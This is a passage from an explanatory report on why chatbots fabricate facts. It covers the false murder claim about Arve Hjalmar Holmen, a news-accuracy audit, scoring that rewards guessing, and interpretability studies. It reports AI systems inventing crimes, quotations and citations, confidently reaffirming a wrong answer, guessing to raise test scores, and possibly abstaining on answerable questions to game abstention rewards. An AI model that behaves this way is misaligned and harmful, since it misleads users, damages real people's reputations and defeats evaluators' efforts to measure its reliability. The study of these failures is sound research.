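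"After many years in water management" is evasive, because a model could write it without having learned anything about Varnholt. It also looks like an answer, unlike "I don't know", so a user who reads quickly may not notice that the year is missing. The specificity score can help distinguish it from a reply like "in the 2010s", which rules out most of the possible years, while "after many years" rules out almost none.

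A low score isn't always a fault, however. If a user asks roughly when Varnholt took over, the decade is a complete answer. Stock questions can also be useful when a researcher wants to compare many people's answers or an interviewer needs an easy opening. The user who asked for questions for Varnholt had neither aim. A model that has learned little about her could help that user more by asking for her biography, or by offering the five questions with a warning that they would suit almost anyone.

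## Errors recorded in deployed systems

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose the questions and often switched off web search. People who use chatbots ask whatever they like, usually with search available. Individual complaints and audits reveal the errors they encounter. In an audit, reviewers put a fixed set of questions to several products. A complaint can prove that an error happened, and an audit can estimate how often errors happen on its own questions, but neither isolates the cause.

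### A murder that never happened

A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. But the reply gave the right number and sex of his children and the right home town, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group that took up his case.

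The true details made the story more damaging. They identified Holmen, so a neighbour who read it could not easily assume it was about someone else with the same name. They also made the rest easier to believe, because anyone who knew him could confirm the town and the children from memory, whereas checking the conviction would take a search of court records. If a person had written the story, trusting the rest would be fairly reasonable, since a writer who knows the number of a man's sons has probably looked into his life. But a language model can produce a true detail and an invented one in the same sentence without looking anything up. Holmen told noyb that his greatest fear was that someone could read the reply and believe it.

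Factual precision would not measure the harm. If a checker split the reply into three true claims and three false ones, the reply would score 50%, the same as a biography with three correct claims and three wrong dates.

"Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is also a broad request. ChatGPT could choose which facts to mention, or mention very few, and it still invented a crime. Similarly, a broad prompt did little to prevent errors in the biographies of obscure people that Min and colleagues checked.

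The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the model produced the reply. The model may have learned something about Holmen and attached it to a real murder case, or it may have guessed some of the details correctly by chance. A screenshot of one reply is consistent with both explanations.

### Complaints and lawsuits

noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since given online search. noyb agrees that the murder story stopped once ChatGPT began to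 look people up, but argues that the false data may remain inside the model.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending 20 months after filing. One difficulty is whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Under that test, the true details in Holmen's case may also matter legally.

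An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for a public figure. When noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, OpenAI replied that it could not correct it, only block it from appearing in response to certain prompts. A language model does not store a person's birthday in a separate field that a company can change, as a database does.

Courts have had to decide who is liable for such errors. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a Chinese student who received inaccurate information about a university campus from a chatbot. When the student corrected it, the chatbot reaffirmed its answer and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the answer was wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI is not a legal person, so the promise did not bind the company. The company would be liable only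 if it was at fault, and it had warned users about the chatbot's limits and taken steps against hallucinations. The student had also shown no actual harm.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given the warnings ChatGPT displayed. It also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or damages.

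Both companies won even though their chatbots had produced false statements, so successful lawsuits are a poor measure of how often chatbots get facts wrong. Cai sees courts increasingly holding AI companies responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. These two rulings fit that view only in that both courts considered what the company had done to reduce the risk.

### An audit of news answers

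The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 replies from late May and early June 2025 as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria.

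Accuracy covered names, numbers, dates, descriptions of events, and the wording of quotations. Sourcing covered whether the cited source supported the claims, and replies that cited no source could also fail. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of replies and significant sourcing problems in 31%. They also found that 14% lacked important context and 6% blurred opinion and fact. Overall, 45% had at least one significant problem, so about 14% of all replies had a significant problem despite adequate sourcing.

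The four assistants differed much more in sourcing than in accuracy.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four systems had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of replies. Gemini's figure in the first column is about twice ChatGPT's, but nearly all of the difference came from how Gemini handled sources.

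The results for individual questions exclude sourcing and are more directly relevant to the gap between general and specific requests. Each question received about 90 replies.

| Question | Significant problem other than sourcing |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | 46% |
| Is climate change getting better? | 38% |
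| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The questions about the earthquake's death toll and the number of World Cup host countries both ask for a single number. The earthquake question was among the hardest in the audit. The death toll had kept rising after the earthquake, and articles with the earlier figures were still online. The World Cup question, whose answer had been settled for years, was the easiest. The broad question about climate change fell between the two in difficulty. In this set, whether the answer had changed recently was a better guide to difficulty than how narrow the question was. A reply could also fail for missing context or for presenting opinion as fact, so these percentages are not fabrication rates.

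The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use, and some Canadian broadcasters in the study are suing OpenAI. The journalists may have judged misuse of their own material strictly, but anyone can easily confirm many of the errors they describe.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of assistants' replies in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve in accuracy. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones.

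### Wrong details and wrong sources

Some of the incorrect details were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's reply also gave the date of Francis's death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

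Of the 1,053 replies with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. A trade union leader had told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept her meaning but put words she had not said in quotation marks, including "drastic pay reductions". The same reply included two other quotations, attributed to the union and the city council, that the EBU could not find anywhere.

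Errors of detail can also cost users money. Which?, a British consumer group, found that Meta's assistant gave the wrong amount and timings for flight-delay compensation. ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for British residents, who do not need a visa.

Assistants also make sourcing errors, in which the claim itself may be true. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures on China's exports, but neither page it cited contained many of them, and the journalist found them nearly impossible to verify. Several assistants gave plausible links to pages that did not exist, much as models in the citation studies invented journal articles. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

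Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its replies. In 54%, it attributed information to a named organisation in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify. No other assistant did this in more than 4%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its points to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC News.

The wording of the test probably contributed to Gemini's sourcing problems. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. People seldom begin questions that way, so Gemini's 72% may overstate the sourcing problems in ordinary use. The instruction affected the other three assistants much less.

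In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported results from more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Because that figure combines different kinds of failure, it doesn't show how many answers contained a false statement. An accurate answer would also have counted as a failure if it relied on a source the reviewers thought unsuitable.

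### Fact-checkers' tests in 2026

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots on false claims and fake images circulating online and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of Tel Aviv. Grok also falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, a remark that the UK had "lost its moral compass".

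The count of 39 errors comes without a total number of answers, so it can't be converted into an error rate. Full Fact also chose material that was already misleading people, and many of the errors involved recognising a picture or video, which is a different task from recalling a fact. The tests do show that newer products still make such mistakes.

Full Fact also tested the chatbots after publishing its articles. It lists six further mistakes, five of which repeated earlier ones, even though a correct account was then available online. Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

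Results were better for ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions. These ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as asylum support. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions.

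The remaining weaknesses often involved details that change with time or place. Some replies presented old figures or policies as current. Others applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. For example, a reply that patients pay a charge for prescriptions would sound plausible and be right in England, but it would mislead a user in Wales, where prescriptions are free.

Replies to the same question also changed from day to day, so a user who gets a correct answer once may not get it again. The Open Data Institute also found high levels of inconsistency in a separate test of questions about British public services. Audits that collect only one reply per question cannot measure this inconsistency.

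### What live search changes

A chatbot with search finds relevant pages and uses their text to write its answer, so it doesn't need to have learned the fact in training. The user who asked when Varnholt took over the flood agency would probably get 2017, because one of the few dozen news stories about her is likely to give the date.

Web search can greatly improve accuracy on specific questions. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without it. But SimpleQA suits search unusually well, because its questions have short, fixed answers that people had already found online. Search helps less on topics where models make fewer errors without it. For example, browsing reduced GPT-5's error rate far more on biographies than on general concepts.

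Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 one automatically retrieved Wikipedia passage for each PopQA question. Adding the passage changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. In most of the cases where the answer became wrong, the passage did not contain the right one. Today's systems read many more pages and judge them much better, so the percentages are out of date, but the 2025 news audit found errors of the same kind.

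Errors can occur when few pages exist on a question. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. GPB had not reported on the matter, and Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site, but it concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not done so.

Shared names cause another error. If a second Ilse Varnholt had taken over a regional water company in 2014, a search for the name and "took over" could return pages about her. The chatbot might then answer "2014" and give a genuine link to a page with that year. This answer would be as wrong as the invented one, but more convincing. A user could catch the mistake by opening the link if the page made clear which Varnholt it was about.

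The source may also be wrong or unsuitable. When Radio France asked about Musk's gesture, Gemini presented jokes from one of the station's satirical programmes as fact. In June 2025, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the claim to 11 chatbots six days after it first appeared online, and six of them repeated it as fact. A chatbot that relied only on older training data could not have learned the story, but it might still have accepted the question's premise.

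A model can give a wrong answer from a good source by misreading it. Gemini's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods subject to US tariffs on Canada and Mexico. According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

Web search also appears to make chatbots more likely to answer. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news in August 2024 and August 2025. The EBU notes that the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero between those dates, which NewsGuard attributes to the adoption of web search. The share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

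| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Other replies | 51% | 65% |
| Error rate among attempts | 26% | 35% |

If the error rate among attempts had stayed at 26%, answering every question would have raised the share of false replies from 18% to 26%, roughly half of the actual increase. The rest came from a higher error rate among attempts, perhaps because the chatbots now attempted harder questions. The share of answers not counted as false, which should mostly be correct, also rose. But the models and the news both changed during the year, so the comparison can't establish how much of these changes was due to search.

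Users' wording still matters when a chatbot can look things up. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which is too recent to be in their training data. Accuracy varied substantially between regions, and the chatbots were acutely sensitive to flaws in the question. A vague or mistaken question can lead a chatbot to retrieve the wrong pages before it starts writing its answer.

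## Why one-off facts are harder to learn than general patterns

Without web search, a chatbot depends on what it learned in pretraining, where models learn some things far better than others. They rarely misspell a word or forget to close a bracket, but they often get birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use pet photographs to explain the difference. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled photographs, because cats share features that dogs lack. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, no program could learn to predict the birthdays of new pets, because a photograph doesn't show when an animal was born.

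This idea underlies Kalai and colleagues' proof that pretraining leads to errors on one-off facts. They also argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages developers from fixing the problem afterwards.

### From judging statements to writing them

In their proof, Kalai and colleagues use a language model to classify statements as valid or as errors. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so a researcher can pick a threshold and label every statement above it valid and the rest errors. They show that if the model misclassifies many statements this way, it must also generate many false ones.

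Suppose there are V valid statements and E plausible but wrong ones, and the threshold is a probability of 1/E. The researcher tests the judge on a mixture. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which contains no errors, and half are wrong statements picked at random. If J is the share of this mixture that the judge labels incorrectly, then:

Share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2J − V/E − δ

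V/E is usually small for arbitrary facts. For example, a person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much probability to its high-confidence statements as a group, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. Training keeps adjusting the model until no simple improvements like this one remain.

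The factor of two comes from comparing each wrong statement's share of the judge's test with the probability that the model generates it. Each wrong statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share. The judge can also wrongly reject true statements whose probability is below this threshold. A calibrated model gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the source text. There are few true statements, and each one below the threshold can have a probability of at most 1/E, so most of that total must go to false statements.

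The table applies the formula to Varnholt's birthday, assuming that the source text always gives the correct date. Two replies are valid, the correct date and "I don't know", and the other 364 are wrong.

| What the model does | Judge's error (J) | Miscalibration (δ) | Minimum share wrong | Actual share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct date | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
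| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The guessing model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects even the correct date. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is bad at predicting text that gives a date. A model that only repeated passages from error-free training text would also avoid errors, but it would be bad at predicting new text. Pretraining trains models to predict text, so it steers them away from both behaviors.

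The result applies to any model fit to a body of text in this way, regardless of the network's design or whether it predicts one word at a time.

### Estimating how many facts are missing

A model has to guess a birthday that its training text does not contain. Nobody can list all the missing birthdays, but the number that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how common missing ones are. Alan Turing devised this method, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate.

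Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people have their birthday mentioned only once. Deleting one mention at random would have a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the text. Comparing a new mention with the 1,000 is almost the same as comparing the deleted mention with the other 999, so a new mention from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday the training text lacks.

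Even a model that had memorised every birthday in its training text would have to guess the birthdays missing from it, and it would nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In the proof, the errors come from birthdays that never appear in the training data, and the birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. Real models also make errors on facts they have seen a few times, as the earlier results on rare subjects show, so they may make more errors than the proof's minimum.

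The full formula for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

Error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

S is the share of training examples that contain a once-seen fact, E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The term with N accounts for randomness in which facts appear in the training text. With S at 20% and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with ten billion.

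Kalai and colleagues also show that the minimum can't be much higher. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it sees and guesses evenly on the rest. If every question has the same number of wrong answers, E, the model's error rate is at most about S × E/(E + 1). That is just under 20% for birthdays. If each question had only two possible answers, it would be about 10%, because half of the guesses would be right.

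Kalai and Vempala (2024) had proved an earlier version of this result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that did not cover questions or abstentions. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but almost all the sentences of this kind that a program makes up will be false, because most people did not eat that meal there that day. They suggest that if half of such reports appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model would invent about half of the ones it writes.

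### Capitals, grammar and citations

Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals because every capital appears many times in the training text. Since none appears only once, S is zero and the formula predicts no minimum error rate. Grammar and arithmetic are also easier to learn than one-off facts, because a model can learn a rule from examples and apply it to sentences or sums it has never seen.

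Citations don't fit this pattern as well. Authors and publishers usually list a paper in several places, including journal websites and CVs, so few papers should appear only once. Yet the studies of literature reviews found that models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala point out that a network must also use its limited capacity for many other kinds of information.

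Some models can't represent certain patterns at all. Older language programs predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a program makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, the program will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it has learned from.

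A better model can fix errors such as miscounting letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. But reasoning can't recover an arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the training text.

### What the argument implies for overviews

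Kalai and colleagues focus on single factual questions and prove nothing specific about overviews, but their argument may explain why overviews tend to be more reliable. They suggest that a response to an open-ended request, such as one for a biography, could count as an error if it contains any falsehood.

The formula for arbitrary facts assumes that users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. But a model writing an overview can favour the facts that come up most often. It can also rely on general patterns, such as floods arriving sooner on small, steep rivers, which apply even to rivers it has never read about. The year of Varnholt's appointment is not widely repeated, and it can't be predicted from a general rule.

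Models can also get more specific questions wrong than the formula predicts. Suppose the training text lacks 20% of birthdays, weighted by how often people mention them, but 60% of the birthdays of people as little known as Varnholt. A model that guesses when it lacks a birthday will get about 20% wrong if users ask about people in proportion to their fame, and so mostly about celebrities, but about 60% wrong if they ask only about people like her.

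Counting a whole response as wrong if it contains any error can hide the advantage of overviews. If a biography contains ten independent claims and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, 89% of such biographies will contain at least one error, even though 80% of their claims are correct on average. At the 1% error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on general concepts, about 10% of ten-claim answers would contain an error.

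### Experiments with once-seen facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with very simple programs that predicted each item in a film record, such as the director or year, from the item before it. As the share of records seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. The gap between the two shares is consistent with the formula, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

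Miao and Kearns trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some biographies. In one experiment, they showed T5-Small 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last stage of training. The share of false statements in its free writing fell by about 40%, but its accuracy on prompts for particular facts, such as a birthday, stayed roughly the same.

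That result is especially relevant to overviews because the model's free writing became more accurate even though it was no better at supplying a fact on request. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the model more likely to write about facts it had learned well.

The benefit was much smaller for the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating biographies early in training reduced their false statements by 8% to 10%, but repeating them at the end increased errors. The method could also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. All the models were very small by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so tests by other groups on larger models would be useful.

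### From pretrained models to chatbots

The formulas describe models after pretraining, but chatbots also go through post-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the model's answers. When the miscalibration δ is large, the formulas don't guarantee many errors, so they can't predict how often ChatGPT will get birthdays wrong.

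Kalai and colleagues reject the view that fabrication is inevitable. They give the example of a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. Santosh Vempala, presenting their work in December 2025, said that post-training could in principle reduce fabrication to zero.

The assumption that the training text contains no errors matters less. Real training text includes falsehoods that a model may repeat, so dropping this assumption would probably raise the error rate.

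The assumption that facts are arbitrary is a bigger simplification. The proof treats every possible answer as equally likely until the model has seen the right one. But a model that knows when Varnholt graduated could rule out many years for her appointment. Kalai and Vempala similarly point out that a model could often guess what people with predictable eating habits had for lunch. So the formula may overstate the errors for facts that other information helps to predict.

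The theory also leaves out questions that lack necessary information. If a user asks about "phones" without indicating that they mean landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones may be useless.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain more often, but most tests give no credit for abstaining. On a test scored by accuracy, even a model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly has a higher expected score if it guesses than if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A true but cautious answer, such as "sometime in autumn", may also earn nothing.

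Nine of the ten influential tests examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer that may contain factual errors, but only 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer.

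A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is:

p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this penalty as 2.) The table shows how the penalty affects a model with a 60% chance of being right.

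| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if more likely to be right than | Expected score from answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Several national exams have used penalties like these for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in every question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. They want developers of widely used tests to do this, because a few specialised tests of fabrication can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

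### A consistency check on SimpleQA

To show how scoring can discourage a useful improvement, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models in February 2026. They added a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

The table shows results without and with the check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. For the net scores, the question stated the scoring rule.

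| Model | Correct | Wrong | Net score with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 14 → 17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, by about two thirds for three of them. But it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was one point, the check improved every model's score.

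When wrong answers were penalised, the check was worthwhile even if the question didn't mention the penalty. In that case, it raised Gemini's net score from 43 to 52. Stating the penalty also helped models without the check, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok's from 2 to 22.

The models still guessed too often when the penalties were higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

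The check also slightly improved accuracy when the question stated that there was no penalty. However, for those questions Kalai and colleagues used a version that chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

Accuracy can also understate what a cautious model has learned. Kalai and colleagues retested the two small OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini and the more cautious GPT-5-mini. On ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini was again less accurate (16.0% against 20.6%). When the questions included an instruction to give a best guess, it was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower score on the ordinary questions came from its caution.

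### Whether better scoring would change chatbots

The SimpleQA experiment used finished models, so it doesn't show that accuracy scores made them guess. In its summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is that developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models, and so end up favouring models that guess.

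This is plausible, but companies do not always choose the most accurate model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA questions. Developers facing many of the same tests have also produced models that behave very differently. The "hallucination rates" that Artificial Analysis reported in late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

Customers may also prefer a chatbot that always answers. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce fabrication but warns about their effect on user experience. KRWG (2026), a public broadcaster in New Mexico, predicts that users would leave for a competitor that gave definite answers, even wrong ones. If so, changing the tests would remove only one reason to train models to guess.

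KRWG also reports an objection from Hao Peng of the University of Illinois, who expects that models trained to say "I don't know" will learn to exploit that reward too. For example, a model might abstain on questions it could have answered. Testing with several stated penalties for wrong answers helps somewhat, because a model that abstains too often will lose points when the penalty is low. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state a penalty, so a model could do well on these tests and still be more or less cautious than a user wants.

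Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and have improved less at recognising which facts they lack. Even a model with a perfect incentive to abstain could be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still give no clue about which answers are wrong. This happens, for example, if the model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers compare a random right answer with a random wrong one and record how often the right one has the higher confidence. Chance would give 50%. Yona and colleagues report that results on realistic factual questions usually fall between 70% and 85%.

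In a simulation, a model that scored 71% on this measure got 25% of questions wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 39 of the 75 in a set of 100 questions. A model that scored 85% would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

The SimpleQA results suggest that some real models can filter out wrong answers while losing fewer right ones than the simulation did. The consistency check removed about 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and about 14% of its right ones, and the figures for Gemini were almost the same. The simulation had a stricter target, removing 80% of wrong answers, but it lost a much larger share of right ones. Every model in the experiment still lost some correct answers, as expected from the argument by Yona and colleagues.

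They propose that a model give uncertain answers with a suitable warning, such as "I think she took over in 2014, but I'm not sure". The warning should reflect how likely the model is to give a different answer if asked again. This would keep correct answers that an abstaining model would withhold, and users could see which ones to check. SimpleQA's scoring doesn't count such warnings, so a model can't score higher by giving them. Kalai and colleagues agree that tests should eventually take hedges into account.

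## What happens inside a model that lacks a fact

Tests that reward guessing may explain why developers end up with models that guess, but they do not explain how a particular model produces the answer "2014" when asked about Varnholt. The model may not have detected that it lacked the year, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. It may even have learned the right year and failed to produce it. The reply looks the same in each case, so researchers study the activity inside the model.

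A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which each of its layers transforms in turn. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers train a second network to re-express the lists as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by the texts that activate it, such as mentions of basketball. A simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. A feature can track something without influencing the reply, so researchers also turn features up or down while the model is running and see whether the reply changes.

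### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature responded to the film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the made-up "20 Angry Men".

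The researchers then altered these features in the chat version of the model. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined to answer almost every question about unknown names, and even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Turning up the "known" feature had a weaker effect, but it could produce fabrications. For example, the model normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the feature turned up, it answered 1 August 1994.

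Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a version of the model that had only been pretrained. This suggests that models learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and then learn in post-training to use that distinction when declining to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found a feature in another small Gemma model that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". If one right and one wrong answer were compared, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model's activity therefore gave a weak warning of an error, even when the model went on to answer.

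### A known researcher and a paper he did not write

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They tested the model on an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked about his sport in a chat, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of him.

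In Haiku's chats, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A name like Michael Jordan instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow Haiku to reply "Basketball". On this account, Haiku declines unless something signals that it can answer, so it doesn't have to detect that a fact is missing.

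That signal can be wrong. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. The error seems to have happened like this:

1. The chat format activated the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activated several "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's name had.
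3. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, although Haiku had not recalled a paper by Karpathy.
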